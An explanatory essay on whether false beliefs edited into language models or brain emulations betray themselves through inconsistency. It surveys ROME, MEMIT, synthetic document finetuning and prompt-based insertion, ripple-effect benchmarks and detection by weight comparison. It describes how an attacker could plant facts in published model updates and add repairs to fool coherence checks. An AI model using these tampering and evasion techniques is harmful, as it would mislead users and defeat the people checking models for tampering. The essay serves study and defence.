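# Whether edited beliefs betray themselves through inconsistency with the rest of a mind

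## What is an edited belief, and how could it give itself away?

A language model is a program that continues text. What it outputs about the world depends on numbers stored inside it, so changing those numbers can change the output. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, built a method for doing this one fact at a time. In an example from the project's web page that later researchers have often reused, a small change to a few of GPT-J's six billion stored numbers makes the model treat the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome.

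Suppose a user now asks the edited model which river runs near the tower. "The Seine" would be inconsistent with the edited belief, because the Seine does not run through Rome, but "the Tiber" would fit it. The question is whether such inconsistencies reliably expose tampering, in language models and in any other digital mind that an outsider can edit.

A planted belief is a belief or memory that someone else wrote into a mind, rather than one the mind acquired through its own experience or reasoning. Its dependent beliefs are those that should change if it changes, such as the one about the river. An edit's ripple is the full set of changes that should follow from it. Repairs are further changes an attacker makes to the dependent beliefs so that they agree with the planted one.

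The blog post *But is it really in Rome?* tested the Rome edit on GPT-2 and GPT-J, both small and old by now. When the prompt included the words "Eiffel Tower", the edited model wrote about a tower in Rome. Without those words, it behaved as it had before the edit. It began writing about the Colosseum, and when prompted about Paris, it still placed the Eiffel Tower there.

### Weights, activations and facts

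A model's weights are numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed. Its activations are numbers it computes from those weights and the text it is given, anew for each input. A change to the weights therefore affects every later conversation, while a change to the activations lasts only while the text that caused it remains in the input. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer updates a list of numbers for each token. Within a layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step processes each token separately. The model then uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token.

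Researchers who edit facts usually write them as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). To test which object a model gives, a tester turns the subject and relation into the start of a sentence and looks at how the model continues it. A knowledge edit changes the object, in this case from Paris to Rome. Answering the river question takes at least two such facts, the city where the tower stands and the river that runs through that city, and the edit changes only the first.

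### How to write a false fact into a model

A locate-and-edit method begins by looking for the place where the model keeps the fact. Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 factual statements in three ways: normally, then with random noise on the subject's name so that the model tended to lose the answer, then with the same noise but with one activation put back to its clean value. If that single repair brings the answer back, the activation matters. The feed-forward steps in the middle layers stood out, at the last token of the subject's name. The editing method that followed, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats one feed-forward matrix W as a lookup table: a vector k that stands for the subject goes in, and a vector carrying what the model has on that subject comes out. The editor computes k by averaging over short texts that end in the subject's name,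 searches for a new output vector v that makes the model produce "Rome", and replaces W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

Here C estimates how subject vectors in general are spread, based on a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k cancels the old output and leaves exactly v. For another subject with vector q, the output shifts by Λ times the number kᵀC⁻¹q, which is small when the two vectors have little in common, so most other facts survive. The procedure includes no step for finding and updating related facts, such as those about rivers. It doesn't even change the same fact stated in reverse. Meng and colleagues note that a model stores "the Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the sentence that starts with Seattle, and that changing both takes two edits. MEMIT, the successor to ROME, spreads the change over several layers and can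 handle thousands of facts. AlphaEdit is a later method of the same family.

In synthetic document finetuning (SDF), training determines which weights change. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "universe context", several paragraphs describing a world in which the false fact is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences. A language model then drafts and revises textbooks, news articles and academic papers set in that world. Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. An attacker can use the universe context to decide in advance how related facts should change to fit the false one. In the paper's example, gravity weakens with the cube of distance, so either the year changes length or some mechanism preserves it, and the context can state which. A context for the Roman tower could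 put it on the bank of the Tiber, and thousands of documents would then repeat that detail along with the false fact.

Facts placed in a prompt shape a model's activations for as long as they stay there, but they don't change its weights. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, compared this method with SDF, mainly on a small model, Qwen3-8B. When the ordinary model went along with a false fact from its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as the source, which is a clear giveaway. They then trained a hybrid on documents about some ten thousand false facts, each document preceded by its fact in a tag, so that the model would treat any new fact in the tag as its own knowledge. On simple questions about facts it had not trained on, the share of answers that used the fact without citing the prompt rose from 0.09 to 0.86. The hybrid's weights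 have changed, but inspecting them does not reveal which false fact the next prompt will contain.

### Minds stored as data

An emulation is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce that person's mind. No human emulation exists. If one did, it would consist of data describing the neurons, the connections between them, the strength of each connection, and the activity passing through them at a given moment. Whoever held the data could copy, pause or rewrite the emulation. The connection strengths would correspond roughly to an artificial neural network's weights, and the activity to its activations.

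An attacker with write access would still have to find out which connections carry what before planting a memory, and nobody can yet read a human brain at that level. But an emulation would be much easier to study than a living brain. An experimenter could run it a thousand times from the same starting point, altering one thing each time, which is how Meng and colleagues searched GPT-2 XL.

### The attacker and the checker

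Suppose an attacker can edit a model's beliefs and a checker wants to know whether anyone has. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that current editing methods suit the attacker rather well. Free software implements them, and most need only a single example of the new fact. MEMIT takes almost 170 seconds to change ten facts in LLAMA-7B. MEND, which uses a second network to predict the weight changes, takes less than seven seconds once that network is trained. ROME alters one matrix in one layer, and the edited model runs as fast as before. Some edits damage a model's general abilities, but Youssef and colleagues point to later versions that avoid much of this. They also expect users who notice a wrong answer to blame it on the ordinary unreliability of language models.

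An attacker may know only the fact to be changed, or may know the mind's other beliefs well enough to foresee much of how the change should affect them. An attacker who has seen the checker's list of questions only has to make the answers to those questions consistent with the edit.

The mind may check its own beliefs. It can take as long as it likes, but the attacker could also have altered the memories and habits of reasoning it uses to check, and it may have nothing to compare its beliefs with. An outside checker may be limited to asking questions, or may also be able to read the weights and activations. Detecting an edit is much easier if the outsider has a trustworthy earlier copy of the mind, because comparing the two files number by number immediately shows that something changed.

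Evidence of a change does not show that the change was illegitimate. People often retrain models for honest reasons, and an emulated person would presumably change with every day of experience. Youssef and colleagues describe a model that someone publishes as an improved summariser of news. The update may really improve the summaries and still carry a few planted facts, because the sites that host models do not verify that an update comes solely from the training its publisher describes.

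### Three ways of being caught

An edit can show up as a contradiction among the mind's beliefs, as a physical trace in its weights or activations, or as a mismatch with an outside record such as a map, a photograph or a log of changes.

A coherence check looks for tampering by comparing a mind's beliefs with one another. Human raters do something similar when they follow the rating guide in *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024). In its worked example, the Rome edit, they read one passage about the tower and another about a related entity, and judge whether each conflicts with the new fact, with itself or with the other passage. A real checker does not know what the attacker changed, or whether anyone changed anything, so it cannot make the comparison with the new fact.

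*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) shows how much of an edit's physical trace someone can recover by comparing the edited and unedited models. Friedman and Song used MEMIT to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They then ran the same sentence through both versions and compared the active features, which are patterns of activation that tend to go with a recognisable topic. Features for the Louvre and the Grand Palais disappeared, and features for Italy, Roman legions and rival popes appeared. The new activity clustered at the last token of the tower's name, in layers that MEMIT had changed. One feature with no readable topic appeared at a similar position in 12 of 25 edits, most of them unrelated. Friedman and Song suspect that it tracks the editing process and has little to do with the edited fact.

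They aimed to label the parts of a network rather than catch tampering, and the raw comparison is noisy. Over 500 edits, 94% of the features in the edited model's graph counted as newly active; 14% remained after they discarded changes no larger than those the edit caused on prompts about other facts. A checker without an earlier copy of the model has less evidence. Youssef and colleagues report from their earlier work that simple classifiers can often tell edited facts from unedited ones by the activations and output probabilities, especially after locate-and-edit methods. But the classifiers must be trained on known examples of both kinds, and with some other editing methods they do worse when the tested facts differ from those examples.

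If a mind holds that a landmark is in Rome and also that it is on the Seine, the contradiction alone doesn't show which belief to distrust. An outside record, such as a map, can settle that, but it doesn't explain how the false belief got there. For many private memories, no such record exists.

This section focuses on contradiction because it is the only one of these signs that a mind could look for using nothing but its own contents. An emulation with no earlier copy, no instruments for reading its own storage and no archive it could trust might still ask whether its beliefs are consistent. Researchers still need traces and records to establish which belief was planted, and so whether a contradiction pointed to it. Traces and records also limit what repairs can achieve, because each repair is another write that may leave its own trace and may make another belief disagree with the public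 record.

### In what sense a model believes anything

Sutradhar and Roger say a model "believes" a claim when it behaves as if it does. Slocum and colleagues use a stricter standard, belief depth, which is how far a planted fact affects related reasoning, holds up under challenge, and resembles genuine knowledge inside the model. One of their planted facts is that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. A model that holds this belief deeply should write 450 into the code for a smart oven, take it into account when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, and stand by it when a second model disputes it. To examine the model's internal representations, they use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations to separate statements the model represents as true from those it represents as false.

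Whether a model holds a belief is a matter of degree. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* describes language models as having belief-like tendencies in their behaviour rather than crisp beliefs that are easy to check. Editing a model also doesn't guarantee that it holds the intended belief. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), a researcher who has finished SDF still has to test for the belief as in any other model.

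*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) raises a harder problem for anyone looking for contradictions. A model that learned from many authors may simulate different ones on different prompts. One simulated author could then place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and another in Paris, without any single mind contradicting itself. If a model is more like a database, consistency was never the goal. Later training pushes models towards truthful and consistent answers, but nobody knows how far. So when an edit fails to spread to related beliefs, the cause may be the editing method, the model's limited ability to keep its beliefs consistent, or its imitation of the text it learned from.

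They also point out that it is often unclear what else should change after an edit. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, we still couldn't infer the new address. Similarly, the edit that puts the tower in Rome doesn't specify whether it was built there or moved, or whether it stands near a river. "The Tiber" is therefore not the only good answer, though "the Seine" is still a bad one.

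All this evidence comes from language models and applies to emulations only by analogy. A language model learns from a fixed body of text, and, as Hase and colleagues observe, nothing in that process requires it to revise its beliefs as new information arrives. An emulated person would have a human memory and a lifetime of experience in changing their mind. But both would be stored as data that someone else can rewrite, and in both, one belief bears on another.

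## Why would a planted belief clash with the rest of a mind?

Philosophers argued that beliefs depend on one another long before anyone could edit a digital mind. The best-known statement of the idea is Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), which attacks the assumption that experience can confirm or refute a statement taken on its own. To adapt one of his examples, suppose a woman believes that there are brick houses on Elm Street, but walks down the street and sees none. She might give up the belief, or she might conclude that she took a wrong turn, that someone has demolished the houses, or that she didn't see properly. What she sees conflicts with her belief about the houses only when combined with many other beliefs, about street signs, eyesight and how long houses last.

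Quine pictured everything a person believes, from geography to logic, as a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. When an experience conflicts with the fabric, the person has to change some beliefs, and because beliefs are logically connected, those changes require others. The person has many choices about which beliefs to change, but people tend to disturb the system as little as possible, so most would give up the belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street long before they gave up a law of physics. This picture is usually called the web of belief, after *The Web of Belief* (1970), a short textbook Quine later wrote with J. S. Ullian.

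Quine described how a reasonable person revises beliefs, and an attacker who plants a belief skips that process. A man who learns at forty that he has a brother also knows how he found out, and probably why nobody told him before. He then starts to see parts of his childhood differently. If an attacker plants only the belief that he has a brother, his other beliefs are still those of someone without one, so we might expect a clash. But a particular mind may not revise its beliefs the way a reasonable person would.

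Donald Davidson made the stronger claim that nobody can have one belief without having many. In *Rational Animals* (1982), he discussed a dog that barks up an oak tree, apparently because it thinks a cat has climbed it. Davidson argued that to believe the cat went up that tree, the dog would need many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need water and can burn. He didn't think there was a fixed list of required beliefs, but if the dog had none of this kind, we would have no reason to say that its belief was about a tree. If Davidson is right, an attacker who writes a single sentence into a mind may not have planted a belief.

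### A brother in Cleveland

Dennett (1975), in *Brain Writing and Mind Reading*, applied this kind of reasoning to deliberate tampering. He was examining the hypothesis that the brain stores beliefs as something like written sentences, which a scientist might learn to read. A scientist who can read these sentences should also be able to add one. Dennett therefore imagined a scientist giving a man called Tom the false belief "I have an older brother living in Cleveland", with as much delicate rewiring as the scientist likes.

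In a bar, a friend asks Tom whether he has any brothers or sisters. Tom says he has an older brother living in Cleveland, and the friend asks for the brother's name. If the rewiring has left Tom's reasoning intact, he may wonder what he was saying and take it back. If it has damaged his reasoning, he may deny knowing anything about this brother and insist that he is an only child with an older brother in Cleveland. Dennett concludes that the scientist has failed in both cases. To plant that one belief, the scientist would have to plant many others, perhaps indefinitely many, to keep Tom's reasoning intact and his life story consistent.

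Dennett told the story slightly differently in an earlier essay, *Mechanism and Responsibility* (1973). There Tom is at a party, and he is puzzled that no name, face or experience of a brother comes to mind. He has noticed that memories he would expect to have are missing, but he hasn't yet found a contradiction. A coherence check that only looked for pairs of contradictory beliefs would miss this clue.

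A later retelling, in Big Think's *Why We Can’t Think Outside the Belief Box*, adds a third possibility, in which the patient is embarrassed at not knowing the answers and makes them up. He says his brother is called Alfonso, drives a taxi and lives in the suburbs with his wife and two children. Dennett compares this to Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder in which patients often fill gaps with invented memories. In that case, he says, the surgeon has wired in something that generates a whole set of beliefs. That could save an attacker a lot of work, because the victim would fix some of the inconsistencies himself.

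How much an attacker has to write also depends on how a mind stores its beliefs. Dennett points out that he believes salt is not sugar, New York is not on the moon, and any number of similar things he had never thought about. No brain has room to store them all separately, but a brain could store a core of beliefs and work out the others when it needs them. If so, an attacker who changes something in the core also changes whatever the mind would derive from it.

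However, a mind can't store everything it knows as sentences. If using one stored sentence always required looking up another that explained how to use it, the looking up would never end. Dennett gives the example of a driver on a familiar road who suddenly notices that something has changed, perhaps because a homeowner has painted his shutters. The driver might not have been able to describe the old shutters, but he retained enough information to notice the difference. Tom may know what it was like to grow up without a brother in the same wordless way. A surgeon who edited only Tom's stored sentences would leave that knowledge in place, and Tom might feel that something was wrong without being able to say what.

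### Mrs T and the assassination

Tom has a lifetime of beliefs that the planted one can clash with. In *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, Stich (1983) describes a woman he knew, Mrs T, who had lost nearly all of hers. As a young woman, she had been deeply shocked by the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901. In her seventies she began to lose her memory, though her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. A few weeks before she died, she could still say that McKinley had been assassinated, but she could not say whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, what dying was, or whether she herself had died.

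Almost everyone Stich asked said that Mrs T no longer believed McKinley was assassinated. He admits that he idealised her case a little by supposing that she had lost memories but no other mental abilities.

Mrs T never contradicted herself. She no longer had any view on whether McKinley was alive, so she didn't say that he was. A search for contradictions would have found none, although a few questions were enough to show that something was badly wrong. Isolating a sentence from the rest of a mind leaves only gaps, and a contradiction appears only when the mind also holds something that conflicts with that sentence.

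Another of Stich's examples is closer to tampering. Paul, a man living today, somehow acquires a single sentence from the physics of the distant future: "Hydrogen atoms are single-petaled superheterodyning negentropy flowers." He sometimes says it aloud. Future scientists use those words to express a belief, but Paul knows none of the theory that gives the words their meaning. Stich expects most of us to say that Paul doesn't share their belief, and hardly has a belief at all.

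Other cases are less clear. When Stich's eight-year-old son said that E = mc², he had little idea what followed from it. If he kept up his interest in science, he would come to mean much more by the sentence, but no single fact he learned would suddenly turn it into a belief. Stich also asks whether we share a belief with future scientists who agree that the airship Hindenburg exploded because it was filled with hydrogen but disagree with us about what hydrogen is. Most people he asked were inclined to answer both yes and no.

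### The isolation dilemma

These cases cast doubt on whether we can catch a planted belief by its clash with other beliefs. If the attacker plants only a sentence, a few questions will expose it, but Dennett would say that it was never a belief. If the attacker gives the sentence enough connections to other beliefs for it to count as a belief, those connections seem to remove the clash. A coherence check therefore seems able to catch only sentences that were never beliefs. We can call this the isolation dilemma.

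I think we should resist the second half, because two beliefs can have a close connection and still disagree.

Before the operation, Tom already knows what a brother is and that Cleveland is a city. The planted sentence gets its meaning from beliefs like these, and the surgeon doesn't have to add them. The surgeon has left out beliefs about Tom's own life, such as the brother's name and the holidays they spent together. Tom can understand the sentence without them, and because he understands it, he notices that it contradicts his being an only child.

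Dennett could reply that someone who sees such an obvious contradiction and still asserts both claims doesn't really believe in the brother. That seems right for the man in the bar. But Dennett also allows that ordinary believers are a little inconsistent, so a belief can survive some conflict with others. Suppose the surgeon plants a name, a face and two childhood memories, and deletes the belief that Tom is an only child. Tom gets through the conversation in the bar easily, but he still remembers his father's will, which left everything to "my only child". Most people would say that Tom believes he has a brother, even though asking him about the will would expose the contradiction.

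A coherence check is most likely to work in cases like this one, where the mind supports the planted belief well enough to use it but still holds something that conflicts with it. How common such cases are depends on the mind and the attacker's method. It helps to treat belief as a matter of degree, as Slocum and colleagues do when they measure belief depth in language models.

The first half of the dilemma may also be little comfort to a victim. Dennett recalls a line from Chekhov's *Three Sisters*, "Balzac was married in Berditchev", which stuck in his mind although he never counted it among his beliefs. If someone offered him a thousand dollars to say where Balzac was married, he would answer Berditchev. A sentence with almost no connections can therefore determine what a person does, even with money at stake. If Tom sends money to an address in Cleveland before he wonders about his brother's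 name, the attacker has succeeded, whether or not Tom had a belief.

A planted sentence can do more when it has a few more connections to other beliefs. In *Mechanism and Responsibility*, Dennett imagines a man named Smith who reaches a decision through a long argument that is faultless except that one premise got into his head by non-rational means. Dennett asks whether Smith is responsible for what he does. The example also shows how an attacker could exploit good reasoning. Smith reasons from the planted premise to an action, and checking each step of his argument would reveal no mistake.

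Some philosophers doubt that anyone can plant a belief, however many connections it has. Dennett quotes Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that causing people to change their beliefs by brainwashing or drugs "is not a possible concept". Antony Flew objected that whether people believe something depends on what they are disposed to do now and in future, not on how they came to believe it. Dennett thinks the history does matter. But Flew's test is more useful for detecting tampering, because a planted state that made Tom think and act in every way as if he had a brother would do the same harm whether or not it counted as a belief.

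### Could a belief stand alone?

Davidson's argument and the dilemma both draw on holism, which in its strongest form says that the meaning of each belief depends on all the others. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore attacked holism in *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992), criticizing Quine, Davidson, David Lewis, Dennett and Ned Block in turn. They claimed to show only that holism fails under scrutiny, without relying on Fodor's own rival theory. Akeel Bilgrami replied in *Reference and Naturalism* by challenging Fodor to manage without holism.

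Many arguments for holism share two core premises, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism*. The first is that some of an expression's inferential properties (what follows from it and what it follows from) must be part of its meaning. The second is that if some are, they all are. Atomists usually deny the first premise. They can say, for instance, that "brother" gets its meaning from how the word relates to actual brothers, whatever else the speaker believes. Molecularists deny the second. They can accept that someone who understands "brother" must be willing to infer "male", but not that he must be able to name a brother.

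Molecularism explains how Tom can understand the planted sentence while lacking most of the memories a real brother would have left him. Quine's argument about evidence doesn't rule out molecularism, because we could test beliefs against experience in groups even if each belief had its own meaning. Quine himself went further and treated the whole of science as the unit of empirical significance. Fodor and Lepore devote a chapter to the relation between holism about evidence and holism about meaning.

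The strongest form of holism would also make some clashes hard to describe. Block (1996) explains in *Holism, Mental and Semantic* that if rejecting a sentence changes its inferential role, and that role fixes its meaning, then what a person rejects today is not quite what he accepted yesterday, so it is hard to see how anyone could change their mind. A checker comparing Tom with a copy made before the operation would face the same difficulty. The copy denies having a brother and Tom claims to have one, but strictly they would not mean the same thing by "brother", and so would not disagree. One reply that Block reports is to treat meanings as more or less similar instead of simply the same or different. The checker could then say that Tom and the copy disagree, because they still share nearly all their beliefs about brothers in general.

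On some theories, a mind could store a single belief by itself. Stich argues against one such theory, on which a belief is a sentence in the head, and which belief it is depends on how the sentence would interact with other mental states if they were present. If someone restored Mrs T's other memories, her sentence would combine with them as it used to, and she would conclude that McKinley was dead. So the theory implies that she still believed he was assassinated. It also implies that Paul shares the future scientists' belief, and that Tom's surgeon could succeed by implanting one sentence.

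Stich takes the common reaction to Mrs T as evidence against this theory, but he says he would be very uncomfortable resting his case on such reactions alone, because people's judgments about belief change with how the question is framed. He thinks a theory can be defeated only by a better one.

The dispute makes only a limited difference to someone questioning Tom. A holist can say that Tom never believed in the brother, and a defender of stored sentences can say that he did until he thought about it. Both can predict that he will be unable to name the brother and will take back what he said. But if beliefs are stored sentences, a planted belief could also go unused for years, contradicting others that Tom never happened to think of at the same time. A coherence check would find it only if the questioner asked about the right subject.

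### How to keep the brother

Quine's picture also helps the attacker. He wrote that "any statement can be held true come what may" if we make drastic enough changes elsewhere in the system. He thought a person could protect even a statement close to experience by pleading hallucination or amending a law of logic. If he was right, some set of repairs could make the rest of a mind agree with any planted belief.

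One such repair can resolve several clashes at once. Suppose the attacker also makes Tom believe that his parents gave up their first son for adoption, and that he heard about it only last week. This explains why Tom has no memories of a brother, why he grew up alone, and why the will is worded as it is. Nearly all his old beliefs can stay. Alternatively, the attacker could leave the contradictions in place and damage Tom's ability to notice them. That would be cruder, and his friend in the bar would probably see that something was wrong.

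The checker's job is also harder because Tom can repair the conflict in more than one way. Like the tower's move to Rome, a brother in Cleveland doesn't settle what else should change, so a checker can't list in advance what an honest version of Tom would say about him. When Tom has to choose between believing in the brother and believing he is an only child, the habit of changing as little as possible favours the old belief at first, because so much of his life story depends on it.

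The attack could still be difficult even if Quine is right. His claim implies that suitable repairs exist, but not that they are few or that an attacker could find them. The adoption story is itself a planted belief, and other beliefs depend on it, about Tom's parents, the hospital and the person who told him. Tom will also keep learning new things. He can telephone his mother, and an attacker who has edited only Tom's mind can't control her answer.

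If Tom's mother says that there was never another child, he can again either stop believing in the brother or decide that she is still keeping the secret. After a careless edit, giving up that belief would disturb few of his others. But if the attacker has also planted vivid memories of meeting the brother, Tom may have to change fewer beliefs by deciding that his mother is lying.

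## Do edited facts spread to the facts that depend on them?

Dennett expected a simple follow-up question to defeat a surgeon who implanted in Tom only the belief that he had a brother. Researchers have since run thousands of similar tests on language models. They plant a fact, confirm that the model repeats it, and then ask about facts that depend on it. In the main example from *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023), the planted fact is that the musician Prince has a brother called Nicholas Carminowe.

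### Giving Prince a brother

Cohen and colleagues call their collection of edits RippleEdits. According to the abstract, it contains 5,000 edits, but the breakdown adds up to 4,000: 2,000 facts that had recently been added to Wikidata (a public database of facts), 1,000 false facts about randomly chosen subjects, and 1,000 false facts about subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 questions, grouped into six tests.

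| Test | Question after the edit | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Carminowe's profession now counts |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe now counts, because Prince founded the label |
| Subject aliasing | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe, because this is Prince's full name |
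| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, other than Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

They used ROME on four models, from GPT-2 XL to the 20-billion-weight GPT-NeoX, and tried MEMIT and MEND on some of the smaller ones. They counted only edits that had worked, and only questions for which the model already had the other facts it needed. So neither failed edits nor missing facts explain the results.

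Averaged over the six tests, the edited models scored between 38% and 66%. They scored at least 86.8% on subject aliasing in every setting, but did much worse on the other tests. On GPT-2, ROME scored 26.5% on logical generalization and just under 38% on each kind of composition. MEND scored higher on logical generalization, at 39.1%, but lower on the two kinds of composition, at 17.0% and 13.6%. All three methods also scored below 40% on relation specificity, so the edits often changed facts that should have stayed the same, such as who Prince's mother was.

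In some tests, edits spread less well when the subject was popular. When Cohen and colleagues used ROME on GPT-J, logical generalization was 53.8% for random subjects but 5.5% for popular ones. They suggest that popular subjects have more facts connected to them, so an edit requires more changes. This fits Quine's picture of beliefs as a connected web.

Cohen and colleagues got the best overall results without changing any weights, by putting the false fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". This beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA-7B and by more than 10 on GPT-NeoX. With this method, GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, averaged between 77.7% and 90.3% depending on the group of edits. But it scored only 31.0% on logical generalization for popular subjects, partly because it often declined to answer. The method also has a drawback for an attacker, because Sutradhar and Roger found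 that an ordinary model usually names the prompt as the source.

Cohen and colleagues also sorted the models' wrong answers by type, taking 200 failures for each of several combinations of model and method. With ROME, the model gave the old answer in only 20.5% to 27% of the failures. In the rest, it wrote something like "unknown" or "a mystery", or gave a different wrong answer or an unrelated one. A checker who looked only for the old belief would miss most of these failures. They are often more like Tom failing to name his brother than like Tom insisting that he is an only child.

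### Longer chains

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested chains of up to four facts. In one chain, Andrew Stanton created the film WALL-E, Stanton worked for Pixar, and Pixar is headquartered in Emeryville. The researchers edited two facts, making James Watt the film's creator and moving his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. They then asked in which city the employer of WALL-E's creator is headquartered. The answer should change from Emeryville to Beijing, although the question mentions neither Watt nor Glasgow.

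Direct recall of the new facts in GPT-J was 96.2% after editing with MEMIT and 88.3% with ROME. But accuracy on the chained questions fell from 40.5% before editing to about 7% with either method. These figures are generous because Zhong and colleagues asked each question in three phrasings and counted it as correct if any one of the answers was right.

Letting the model write out its reasoning helped somewhat, and raised ROME's score to 19.9%. The results with reasoning, as percentages of questions answered correctly, also show how much the length of the chain mattered:

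| GPT-J | Two facts | Three facts | Four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 39.5 | 31.1 | 52.4 |
| After ROME | 37.3 | 10.0 | 7.7 |
| After MEMIT | 23.3 | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| After MEND | 11.3 | 13.4 | 9.6 |

Editing with ROME barely lowered scores on two-fact chains but lowered them sharply on longer chains, which also contained more edits. Zhong and colleagues had changed every fact in more than 40% of the four-fact chains. When they changed only one fact in a chain, the score fell from 29.1% before editing to 23.7% after it. When they changed four, it fell from 53.9% to 5.0%. The sharp drop on longer chains therefore overstates the difficulty for an attacker who wants to plant only one belief.

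Even a single edit can fail to spread to the facts that depend on it. Zhong and colleagues made a second set of questions from real changes in the world, such as a new British prime minister. Each question relied on a chain of facts, one of which had been edited. ROME inserted every new fact, yet accuracy when the model reasoned before answering fell from 46.8% to 11.3%. The 46.8% is slightly inflated because they counted outdated answers from the unedited model as correct.

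### Why some facts follow an edit and others don't

In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to predict which dependent facts an edit would reach. For example, if an edit changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from American to Syrian, his language should probably change from English to Arabic. Whether the model makes the second change seems to depend on how far the two facts rely on the same weights.

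Qin and colleagues measure this with gradients. A fact's gradient is a list with one number for every weight in the model, showing how much a small increase in that weight would raise the probability of the right answer. Their measure, GradSim, compares the directions of two such lists:

GradSim = cos(∇P(a₁ | q₁), ∇P(a₂ | q₂))

Here q₁ and q₂ are the two prompts, a₁ and a₂ are their answers, and P is the probability the model gives each answer. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Moving the weights a small distance along the first fact's gradient would change the probability of the second answer roughly in proportion to the dot product of the two gradients, so when the gradients are similar, making one answer more likely also makes the other more likely.

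ROME and MEMIT don't change weights in exactly this way, so Qin and colleagues tested whether GradSim works for these methods too. Using RippleEdits questions on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, they found that facts with a higher GradSim picked up the edit better, with a correlation of up to 0.85. They don't claim that similar gradients cause the spread. The data also form two clusters, which they think are successful and unsuccessful edits, and this split may account for part of the correlation.

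Because GradSim depends on how the model stores facts, it can be high for statements that logic would keep apart. After the edit, both models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". Qin and colleagues found that a fact and its negation had very similar gradients, so raising the probability of "Syria" for one raised it for the other. (Their abstract lists negation among the failures with low similarity, but their results show the opposite.)

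When asked what language DiCaprio speaks, the edited models also tended to answer "Syria", repeating the planted word instead of inferring "Arabic" from it. The gradient for "Syria" was much closer to the edited fact's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic" was. Edits hardly spread across languages. When Qin and colleagues edited a fact in Chinese or English in Baichuan, which was trained on both, the model did poorly on the same fact in the other language, and GradSim was mostly near zero.

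An attacker could use this kind of measure to guess which dependent beliefs will need repairs. A checker could also use it, but only after deciding which belief to suspect. Researchers are still looking for better predictors. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) proposes one based on how entangled the model's internal representations of two facts are.

### Attempts to make edits spread

MeLLo, built by Zhong and colleagues, keeps the false facts outside the weights, as sentences in a separate memory. The model splits a question into smaller ones, answers each, and checks each answer against the most relevant stored sentence. With GPT-J, its accuracy on chained questions was 38.9%, compared with 11.8% for MEMIT. But anyone who found the memory could read the false facts in plain English.

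In *RIPPLECOT*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) put the new facts in the prompt, along with worked examples of reasoning from a changed fact to its consequences. With five examples, GPT-J answered about 80% of the MQuAKE questions, and did almost as well on four-fact chains as on two-fact ones. GPT-4o reached 87.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85.2%. These two larger models scored 79.1% and 75.8% when simply asked to think step by step, so they needed little help to reason from a false fact to its consequences.

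The task would be harder for an attacker than these scores suggest. The worked examples came from MQuAKE itself, and Zhao and colleagues show prompts that state every changed fact in the chain, so the model only has to combine them. On RippleEdits, their method scored 47.5% with GPT-J, slightly below MEMIT's 50.2%.

Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, tried to make weight edits spread by themselves. MEND trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, to make changes that carry over to paraphrases of a new fact. *PropMEND* instead trains its hypernetwork on questions that depend on the fact.

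Liu and colleagues also found a weakness in RippleEdits. For 31.9% of the questions about related facts, the answer appears word for word in the edit. For example, a model can correctly name the founder of Paisley Park Records by repeating "Nicholas Carminowe" whenever Prince is involved. When they simply trained a small Llama model on each new fact, it correctly answered 76.0% of the questions that allowed copying. It scored 7.8% on questions about consequences that did not allow copying, slightly worse than with no edit. Their hypernetwork scored 22.4% on these harder questions, and MEMIT scored 12.7%.

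Some of the remaining failures occurred because the model lacked other facts it needed, since many RippleEdits questions concern obscure people and places. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote new questions that linked invented people to well-known things. For example, they gave a model the fact that Adam Jacobson was born in the US, then asked for the currency of his country of birth. Their hypernetwork scored 64.0% when it had trained on similar questions, but 17.7% when neither the real-world entities nor the relations had appeared in its training. On those unfamiliar questions, the unedited model scored 9.1% without the fact in its prompt and 51.9% with it.

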